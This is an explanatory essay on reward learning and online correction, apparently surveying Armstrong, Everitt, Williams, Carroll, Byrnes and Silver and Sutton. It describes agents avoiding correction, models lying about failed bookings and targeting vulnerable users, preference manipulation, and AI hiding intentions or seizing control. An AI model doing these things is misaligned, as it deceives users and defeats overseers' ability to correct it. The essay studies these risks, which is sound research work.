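*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent has a reason to influence what reward it learns. The agent has a single life, in which it learns its reward function while trying to earn reward. In the main example, a child asks one of its parents which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child's reward function rewards becoming a banker, which is easy, and the child gets a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor",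 the child gets only 1. The child therefore gets more reward if the parent says "banker", whether or not banking is the right career.

### Three beliefs about the parents

A reward-learning process, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, gives each possible reward function a probability based on the agent's history of actions and observations:

P(reward function | history)

The child's history consists of which parent it asked and what that parent answered. If the answer was "banker", the banker reward function has a probability of 1, and if it was "doctor", the doctor reward function has a probability of 1. Whether the child can exploit this rule depends on what it believes the parents will say.

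| The child's belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

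A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. For example, a child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. It earns 10 by asking its mother and 1 by asking its father. If the child instead believes each parent is equally likely to say either career, asking either one gives an expected reward of 5.5. No policy can then change the expected reward function, so the process is unriggable.

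In an uninfluenceable process, the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, their shared opinion is such a fact, and the child can learn it from either of them.

If the parents answer independently, there is a one in four chance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that family, which parent the child asks determines its career, although the child does not know this when it asks. The two answers cannot both reveal some existing fact about the right career, because they contradict each other.

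### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can manipulate an unriggable process without changing the average. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it plays on each result. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable.

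After a swap, however, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Ignoring draws, it could expect a reward of 0.5 from playing to win against an equally good opponent, and almost 1 from playing to lose. It therefore reverses its goal and loses on purpose.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process gives the same expected reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions has one fixed outcome, is always large enough.

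In the example where the parents answer independently, the new process gives each kind of family a fixed mixture of the two reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the mixture is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. If they would disagree, it is half of each. When the mother says "banker", the father is still equally likely to give either answer, so the child averages these two mixtures and gets the banker function. The other answers work out in the same way. A fact about the family now determines the reward function, as an uninfluenceable process requires.

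This theorem offers less protection than it might seem to, because the two processes have the same expected rewards and so the same best policy. An uninfluenceable version of the chess agent would still lose on purpose. It would be learning about an artificial fact, like a reward function that rewards banking and penalizes medicine, which neither parent recommended. A designer therefore also has to check that the learned reward depends on the facts that matter.

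A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", but asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whatever the child's career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father gives a higher reward under both functions, at 10 instead of 9 for the banker function and 1 instead of 0 for the doctor function. The child accepts a certain loss in order to end up with the easier goal. With an unriggable process, an agent that follows its best policy never accepts such a loss. For every riggable process, the paper shows that some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

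### The agent that asked nobody

Armstrong and colleagues also built the example as a small grid and trained agents in it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from trial and error how much reward each action leads to. From its starting square, the agent can go north to collect money or south to collect a stethoscope. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and the agent asks a parent by stepping onto their square. Collecting the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker function, and collecting the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function. Every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor functions.

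They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her. They counted her answer as correct. The table gives the rewards for each agent's best policy.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward under the correct function | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
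| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but they agree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent could ask the father and fetch the stethoscope in three turns, for a reward of 0.7. If it takes the money without asking anyone, the mixed reward function gives it half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn, or 4.9. It therefore takes the money, which is worth nothing under the correct function. The agent learned in training that asking leads to the doctor function, but its reward function changes only when it hears an answer.

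For the same reason, an agent that can be sure its mother will say "banker" still makes a detour to hear her say it, which reduces its reward by 0.4. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

The 2.45 for independent answers depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer had counted instead, the standard agent would have earned the full 5.2. When both parents say "doctor", the result is the same whichever parent counts, so it is solid evidence that an agent can learn to avoid correction, at least in this small world.

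Rules that look sensible can create the same incentive. *learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives the example of an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Once it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, it must accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects the truthful guard to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide. It can stop investigating, or use the delay to force the guard to say "death". The high threshold, which a designer might set to prevent hasty updates, gives the AI time to interfere.

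### The counterfactual remedy

Suppose a person will write down a reward function and put it in an envelope in an hour, and an agent must maximise whatever function the envelope then contains. The agent could put in a function of its own. But if it must maximise the function the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, forging a note is useless, because the forgery is no evidence of what the person would have written.

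Armstrong and colleagues use this example to explain a method that can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy, and the agent adopts the reward function that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | environment) = Σ P(history | default policy, environment) × P(R | history)

The sum covers all possible histories. The agent's real actions do not appear in it, so they cannot change the answer. They can only help the agent find out which environment it is in.

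*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an earlier, more practical example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses 1 each time it checks a customer's ID. A human checks 1% of the customers whose ID the robot did not check, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it.

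Half the customers are adults, and appearance correctly indicates age two-thirds of the time. If the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks too young, the risk of a fine is about 0.7%, and the robot can almost always sell the customer a drink later. Its expected reward is about 0.99, compared with 0 if it refuses to give the wristband. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband.

To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the reward for a drink depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Checking everyone would be a poor policy, with an expected reward of −1 per customer, but it works as the default policy because it would reveal each customer's age. The robot does not actually check IDs, so it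 still misjudges the third of customers whose appearance is misleading.

For more complicated tasks, it may be hard to find a default policy that draws out what people want while influencing them as little as possible. The agent must also predict what people would have done in a hypothetical situation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is possible only if the agent can learn what causes people to update the reward, and if those causes work the same way in the real and the hypothetical situation. They add that the prediction can take a lot of computation, and that the agent may ignore a genuine update if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

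That last problem is serious for online correction. Suppose a household robot's default policy is to stay in its charging station, and its owner rewards it for collecting coins. The robot brings home some poisonous coins, the dog falls ill, and the owner changes the coin coefficient from 0.3 to −0.3. The robot reasons that if it had stayed in its station, the owner would not have discovered the poison and would have left the coefficient at 0.3, so it goes on collecting coins. People often notice an error only because of something the agent did, and under this version of the remedy, the agent disregards what they learned from it.

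Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is not useful when people want actual control over an agent while it acts. For that, they propose making the reward depend on events the agent cannot affect, such as the human's random ID checks. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer must settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

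Protecting the learning process also does not stop an agent from manipulating people in other ways. In a comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, a reader imagines an agent whose reward function will always be the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this function, so the learning process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

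### Agents that do not foresee the update

The proofs assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the reward it will learn. Everitt and colleagues examined what happens when an agent leaves such changes out of its plans. In their grid, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

R = θ_diamond × diamonds in the goal area + θ_rock × rocks in the goal area

The coefficients mistakenly reward rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the coefficients change to the user's intended values, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also change them by stepping on two special squares. The agent's behavior depends on which coefficients it uses to judge future events and on whether it expects the coefficients to change.

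| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will actually receive, including after any change | Sets both coefficients to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges the future by its current coefficients, and foresees that a change would alter its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its current coefficients, and plans as if they will never change | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |

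An agent that ignores future changes to its reward has no reason to resist them. The robot arm was such an agent, since it planned as if nobody would push it again. Bailey's foragers also had little to gain from steering RULE, because RULE mainly changed their children's rewards.

However, an agent that is indifferent in this way will not protect its coefficients from accidental changes, and it has no reason to seek a correction it needs. In the grid with two parents, it would go straight to the money even if both parents were going to say "doctor", because it would not expect their answers to change its reward. It would accept an answer a parent called out, but it would never go and ask for one. The guarantee also fails if the coefficients affect the world directly. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them.

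An agent can learn to avoid a correction without understanding the update rule, as long as its training includes enough corrections and rewards it for avoiding them. The standard agent that avoided asking its parents learned this way, using Q-learning. Its current reward function was part of the situation it learned about, and it was rewarded according to the function it had at the end. Over many episodes, it found that asking led to less reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward, because it rates each action as if the agent will go on to take the actions that currently look best, but this agent still learned to avoid such changes.

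### Language models that learned to steer their users

Language models get a lot of such practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters talk to other language models that played the users. After each round of conversations, they trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI later added to GPT-4o's training.

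In one task, the model had to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give a negative rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should go. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Like the agent that asked neither parent, it avoided an event that would have lowered its reward.

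In another task, simulated users talked about problems such as drug use. When as few as 2% of them rated harmful encouragement positively, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. With so few targets, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the behaviour in this task.

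These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model did not need long-term plans to learn manipulation. The researchers also tried optimising over up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether more foresight would worsen the problem.

Most of these results concern models that got better ratings from users whose standards stayed the same. In one task, however, the model could change the users who would later rate it. It advised users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the model's later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. The study is good evidence that ordinary training can lead models to find and exploit weak points in feedback, but it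 cannot show how often real users would give such feedback.

### When the person's preferences change too

The parents' answers in the grid were fixed before the agent arrived. Real preferences can change, partly because of what the agent does, and there may then be no single correct reward function for it to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. The ratings he gives at each step add up to 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that maximises their total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

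A system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to do this, but short planning creates other problems. Clickbait earns attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans too few steps ahead to account for that loss would favor it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

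They also compared eight objectives for such a system and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or could be too cautious to be useful. One resembles the counterfactual remedy, because it judges outcomes by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. In their example, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. Because he would still want to be a poet if left alone, the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. This objective would also give a tutor or therapist no credit for helping someone develop better preferences.

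Preventing all influence would also be a mistake. The numbers in Bob's case could equally apply to a teacher who gets a reluctant student to love mathematics. A designer cannot tell from the numbers alone which kind of influence is acceptable, so someone has to make that judgement.

Recent papers address this problem in chatbots that adapt to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such chatbots but warns that they could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve their wishes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may change a person's preferences and beliefs, with the limits based on the person's meta-preferences, or preferences about how they themselves should change. For example, someone might be happy for a chatbot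 to change their taste in music but not their politics.

Both papers offer arguments, and the proposed limits still need testing. If the chatbot learned a person's meta-preferences from the same conversations in which it could influence them, it might loosen its own limits. Asking people about those limits beforehand, through a separate channel, would make this harder, but they would then need a way to change their minds later.

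## The dispute over correcting an AI's reward as it acts

OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. People may not be able to do this with an agent that acts on its own for months and plans better than they do. David Silver and Richard Sutton nevertheless count online correction among the safety benefits of such agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver and Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect the next generation of AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, replied that their plan would fail, possibly killing billions of people.

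### Rewards from measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton see a weakness in the current practice of training agents on experts' scores. An expert who scores a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will taste, so an agent trained on such scores gets no credit for a good recipe that the expert underrates. Someone who has eaten the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from the consequences of an action, as the eater's report does. Exam results, heart rate, energy use and carbon dioxide levels could also supply grounded rewards.

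No single measurement would make an agent do whatever its user wants, so they propose a neural network that combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The system learns at two levels. The lower level maximises the combined measurements, and the upper level adjusts the network to increase the satisfaction that the user reports. PGRD has the same structure, except that its upper level maximises a formula written by a designer.

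Suppose the reward is 0.3 per thousand steps plus 0.2 per hour of sleep. A hard training plan with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 7.0 a day, and a moderate plan with 10,000 steps and 8 hours earns 4.6. The agent recommends the hard plan, and the user complains of exhaustion. If the upper level responds by changing the coefficients to 0.1 and 0.5, the hard plan earns 4.5 and the moderate one 5.0, so the agent changes its advice. (These numbers are invented, since Silver and Sutton give none.)

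### What Silver and Sutton claim about correction

They write that misaligned reward functions "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". Their example is a well-known thought experiment about an AI that maximises paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward before paperclip production consumes all the Earth's resources. They argue that people do something similar when they set each other goals and revise them after seeing someone game the system.

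This claim is weaker than a promise that correction will come before serious harm. Silver and Sutton say "often" and add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They also accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that do not think in human terms may be harder to understand. The deadline in their example is also very late, because an agent could do enormous damage long before it used up the Earth.

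Even honest feedback that the agent accepts can come too late. If paperclip production doubles every week and people first object when it uses 1% of the world's steel, it would use all of it less than seven weeks later. A reward that takes ten weeks of complaints to change would not be corrected in time. Bailey's populations died out for the same reason when the supply of poison rose faster than their coefficients could fall.

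Silver and Sutton think that delays in the physical world may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. A new drug, for example, still needs trials, however clever its designer. But slower learning does not necessarily delay harm that an agent already knows how to cause. Their chapter contains no experiment or proof on correction, so they base their case on the comparison with human goal-setting and on the general ability of learning agents to adapt.

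### Byrnes's objection to the reward

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents. He disputes the plan for their motives, starting with the use of measurements as rewards. To raise its reward, a fitness agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching it off.

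In the example above, shaking the tracker until it records 40,000 steps, with 8 hours of sleep, earns 13.6 under the old coefficients and 8.0 under the new ones. Shaking beats the moderate plan whenever steps have a positive coefficient. If steps have a negative coefficient, the agent gains by keeping the user still. Changing the coefficients cannot fix this error, because the tracker would still count shaking as steps.

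Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent one more thing to manipulate, since it could threaten people into giving good ratings. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the two-level design. He pictures an upper level that chooses coefficients for 100 measurements, such as company profits and Facebook likes, though he says he may have misread the proposal. He argues that if every combination of coefficients leads to dangerous behaviour, a sophisticated method of choosing between them does not help.

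Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that no combination is safe. He supports this with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down. But Silver and Sutton do not limit themselves to weighted sums. Their network would receive the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and it might learn that a tracker on a paint shaker does not indicate walking. Byrnes answers that a learned reward may change how the agent cheats but does not stop the cheating. The language-model experiments partly support him, because a retrained reward model led to mostly different exploits. They do not show that every possible reward has an exploit as dangerous as the ones he describes.

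### Why the correction may come too late

Even a perfect reward might not protect people from a new kind of plan. An agent that thinks ahead judges its plans by the reward it expects, and those expectations can be badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Trying the plan would normally correct them, but Byrnes points out that this doesn't help if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

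He illustrates the gap between reward and expectation with people who refuse an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their reward. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer who relies on the reward to control an agent would have reason to worry if the agent did the same.

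Developers now deal with faulty rewards by watching what an agent does, turning it off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes thinks this is a good method that will keep working for a while and produce impressive, profitable systems. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers as an obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to correct it could hide its intentions and gather resources until they can no longer stop it.

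Armstrong and colleagues' work on steering reward learning makes it plausible that an agent would avoid correction if it gained by doing so. The work does not establish how capable an agent must be to defeat the people correcting it, or whether they would have much warning. Byrnes expects some failed attempts at deception first, but he fears that developers will train away the visible signs and think they have solved the problem.

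An agent that cared about people would have less reason to deceive them. Byrnes thinks most humans care about others because they have inborn social drives, and that today's language models behave decently mainly because they imitate human text. He expects the agents that Silver and Sutton describe to have neither the drives nor the imitation, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence of good motives. This part of his case does not apply to the many online learners that begin as language models, but it does apply to the plans of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company uses no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors.

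Byrnes argues that rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, would weaken the motive to seize control but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Restraining a hostile agent, he adds, would become harder as it grew more capable. He believes that a safe reward function probably exists and may resemble the source of human compassion, but says nobody yet knows how to write it.

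### Would developers have to solve the problem anyway?

In podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes, Silver is cautious about his proposal, saying that he does not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. He imagines a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being, and which would change its behaviour as soon as its paperclips began to distress people. Byrnes replies that "support human well-being" describes the result Silver wants but not the program that would produce it.

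In a talk, Sutton suggests that people who fear AIs that do not yet exist may be projecting their fear of outsiders onto them. Byrnes thinks people can reason about future AIs from their algorithms, as Silver and Sutton themselves do in the rest of their chapter.

A reader of Byrnes's essay offers a more specific reason for optimism. Agents that cheat on their rewards are not very useful. If a company used a million AI agents as researchers and they wrote convincing papers with false results, progress would stall until the company found a real fix for reward hacking. Developers might therefore have to solve much of the safety problem to build powerful agents at all.

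Byrnes replies that a company could reward its agent by pressing a button, and press it only after checking the result. For example, it could ask the agent to earn a billion dollars and wait until the money was in the bank and had passed an audit. This would work commercially until the agent could seize the button. He adds that it would not work for AI safety research, because experts have disagreed for years about which arguments in that field are sound, so an agent could earn its reward with an argument that was convincing but wrong. The reader thinks that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and that an agent able to earn a billion dollars could probably seize the button too.

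Another participant suggests that the outcome depends on when the patches stop working. If they fail early, before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in safety. If they fail very late, AI may already have helped find a solution. The dangerous case is if they fail in between, when AI can speed up its own development but cannot yet be trusted to make that development safe.

### Byrnes's dilemma about continued updating

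If continued learning draws an agent towards the errors in its reward, a designer might stop the learning. Byrnes has since examined this option and found a dilemma. He distinguishes learning what is true from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, whereas someone who tries a hobby and enjoys it will want to do it again. An agent must keep learning facts to be useful, but its designer could stop or limit updates to its desires.

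If those updates continue, the agent's desires come to match the reward function, including the designer's mistakes. If they stop, the agent keeps the desires it had at that moment, which may already be wrong or become wrong as the world changes. Byrnes compares the agent to a boat steering by a radio beacon on jagged rocks. The boat will be wrecked if it follows the beacon all the way, but will drift if it stops following it.

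The simplest way to stop is to switch off all updates to the agent's desires after a set time. Engineers often end training early so that a network learns the general pattern in its data and not the noise. This works when the right pattern is simpler and the network learns it first. Byrnes doubts that this holds for motives. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and the reward reinforces the second more directly, because people get annoyed when they catch the agent.

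Suppose an agent receives −0.5 for admitting a mistake, 1 for hiding one successfully and −2 for hiding one that people discover, which happens one time in ten. With a learning rate of 0.2 and initial values of zero, a single trial of each lowers the value of admitting to −0.1 and, nine times out of ten, raises the value of hiding to 0.2. The agent then already prefers to hide its mistakes, so stopping early preserves that wrong preference.

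Byrnes therefore looks at ways to block some updates and allow others. A designer might find the concept of human flourishing inside the agent's network, make it a very strong desire and prevent later learning from weakening that desire. But the agent's concept of flourishing would change as it learned more about the world, and the agent would eventually have to apply the concept to situations that no human has considered. Byrnes warns that people underestimate this difficulty because they consult their own moral feelings when they ask whether something counts as flourishing, and the agent would have no such feelings.

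Agents can also protect their own desires from change, as people do when they avoid cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. This helps if the desires are good, but an agent with bad desires resists the correction it needs.

The option that most interests Byrnes comes from his theory of human compassion. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings mainly when people are present, and pauses this learning when they are not. Someone who gains by cheating an absent friend therefore does not gradually learn to stop caring about them. An AI's reward function might need a similar pause, and would have to respond to the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says he no longer thinks the pause is central to where kindness comes from. He does not claim that any of these options solves the problem.

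One reader objected that language models already apply human moral judgement to new situations quite well. Byrnes largely accepts this for today's models, but expects reinforcement learning to shape future models more and imitation of humans to shape them less. His dilemma is therefore most serious for an agent whose motives come almost entirely from its reward.

### The case for continual learning

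In their 2026 position paper, Behdin and colleagues worry more about agents that stop learning. They argue that the world is too complex for a limited agent to master before deployment. Even if its surroundings and goals stayed the same, the agent would meet situations absent from training, and its own actions would alter what happens next. If a reward signal is still available, an agent that ignores it will perform worse than it could. They make an exception for problems that an agent can solve completely, such as checkers, because it then has nothing left to learn.

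One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began to use online reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes the choices available for the next one. The system helped drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new methods in live use. A poor match delays someone by a few minutes, so the company could tolerate mistakes during the test.

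Behdin and colleagues deny that a fixed policy is the safer choice. Developers can test it thoroughly, but it gets worse as the world changes, until it fails or people have to step in, which has its own risks. A learning agent could also adapt to new safety rules without being rebuilt. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the agent behaves unexpectedly. They aim "to make adaptation safer than stagnation" and do not expect to eliminate risk.

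This is a good argument against leaving a policy unchanged for years, but a less convincing one against regular retraining under human supervision. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning, but they would prefer the agent to decide when and how to update. That removes a chance for a person to refuse the update.

Their argument also depends on a trustworthy reward signal, and they acknowledge that a failing sensor could corrupt everything the agent learns. They list click-through rates, revenue and the rate at which users accept suggestions as examples of reliable feedback, but a company can measure all of these accurately and still be wrong to reward them. They also argue that a recommendation system should keep learning because it changes its users' preferences, but Carroll and colleagues showed how the same situation can reward a system for manipulating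 people.

Byrnes could accept most of this for Lyft's system, which has little ability to resist its operators. He would disagree with Behdin and colleagues about far more capable agents, for which he says no one has a trustworthy reward signal.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A fallback policy is useful only if a good outcome is still possible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent finds out only after its first choice, when it is too late to change course. No learning rule can do better than a guess, so the agent needs information from another source.

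Most of the theory of online learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or that someone resets it. Some researchers instead judge an agent only by how well it does from its current situation. By that measure, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible. Behdin and colleagues recognise that many real systems can fail irreversibly and that long-run averages suit them badly. But the alternative they mention, which judges agents on the situations they encounter, could also fail to penalise an agent for getting into a bad situation it can't escape.

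An earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, gives the agent a mentor. At each step the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks, and if it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities:

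μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 100 steps. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

Their first result is negative. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often has regret that approaches 1 in the worst case, which means that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that seldom asks has never asked about most of these sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks add up.

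The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Advice must also carry over between similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L limits how fast the risk can grow with distance. If L is 0.02, using advice from a situation at a distance of 0.5 adds at most one percentage point to the risk at that step.

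The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor for help and reduces the weight of every policy that would have given a different answer. Otherwise it picks a policy according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has recommended that policy's action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

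As the number of steps T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall towards zero. How fast they fall depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, these terms give:

| Dimensions n | Regret term | Share of steps with a question |
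|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These estimates show that a guarantee about the distant future may offer little protection during a realistic period of use. They are not predictions for any real system, because the missing constants could be large and the bounds describe the worst case. A robot's camera image has far more than ten dimensions, although a good summary of it might have fewer.

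An agent may be able to avoid catastrophe by never moving, but then it does no work. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states where some states are impossible to leave and nothing is ever reset. The agent's shortfall in total reward relative to the mentor grows more slowly than time, as does the number of questions it asks. This limit on the shortfall rules out frequent early disasters. If an agent had a fixed chance q of making an early mistake that lost it 1 unit of reward at every later step, its expected loss after T steps would be about q × T, which grows in proportion to time.

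Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in such a world. It shows that online learning can work despite the risk of irreversible mistakes if the agent asks before it acts. Silver and Sutton instead rely on feedback about what an agent has already done.

The guarantee depends on the mentor, since an agent that matches a reckless mentor will be reckless. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. The mentor's policy also stays fixed. If coins become poisonous but look the same, the agent will see a familiar situation and collect them without asking the mentor, unless something else about the situation reveals the change.

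The proof does not resolve Byrnes's objection either, because it assumes that the agent follows the algorithm. An agent that planned to maximise a faulty reward might see the mentor as an obstacle and choose not to ask. The agent might also have ideas that no mentor could judge, and Silver and Sutton want agents that go beyond what human experts recognise as good.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Much of the dispute is about facts. Researchers could test now whether a learned reward function can distinguish real walking from a shaken tracker, and whether it still can after an agent has spent a long time trying to fool it. Companies will learn through their ordinary work whether reward hacking keeps agents from becoming more capable. Whether agents trained without human data come to care about people is harder to determine, because Byrnes expects a selfish agent to act kindly while that serves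 its purposes. The hardest question is whether an agent that can defeat every correction would first give its developers a clear warning. Nobody can safely find out by building one, for the same reason that the agent in "Heaven or Hell" cannot safely try both actions.

Even if everyone agreed on all these facts, they would still disagree about how much risk to accept. A plan with a 95% chance of correcting a faulty reward in time would be excellent for matching drivers with passengers, where failure means some wasted trips. For an agent that could kill everyone, a 5% chance of failure is a reason not to build it, unless someone thinks the benefits or the dangers of waiting justify the gamble. Byrnes thinks the burden of proof is on those who want to build such agents, and that they should have a plausible technical plan first. Silver and Sutton say that agents acting alone over long periods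 require a high bar of trust, but they do not specify what an agent would have to demonstrate to meet it.
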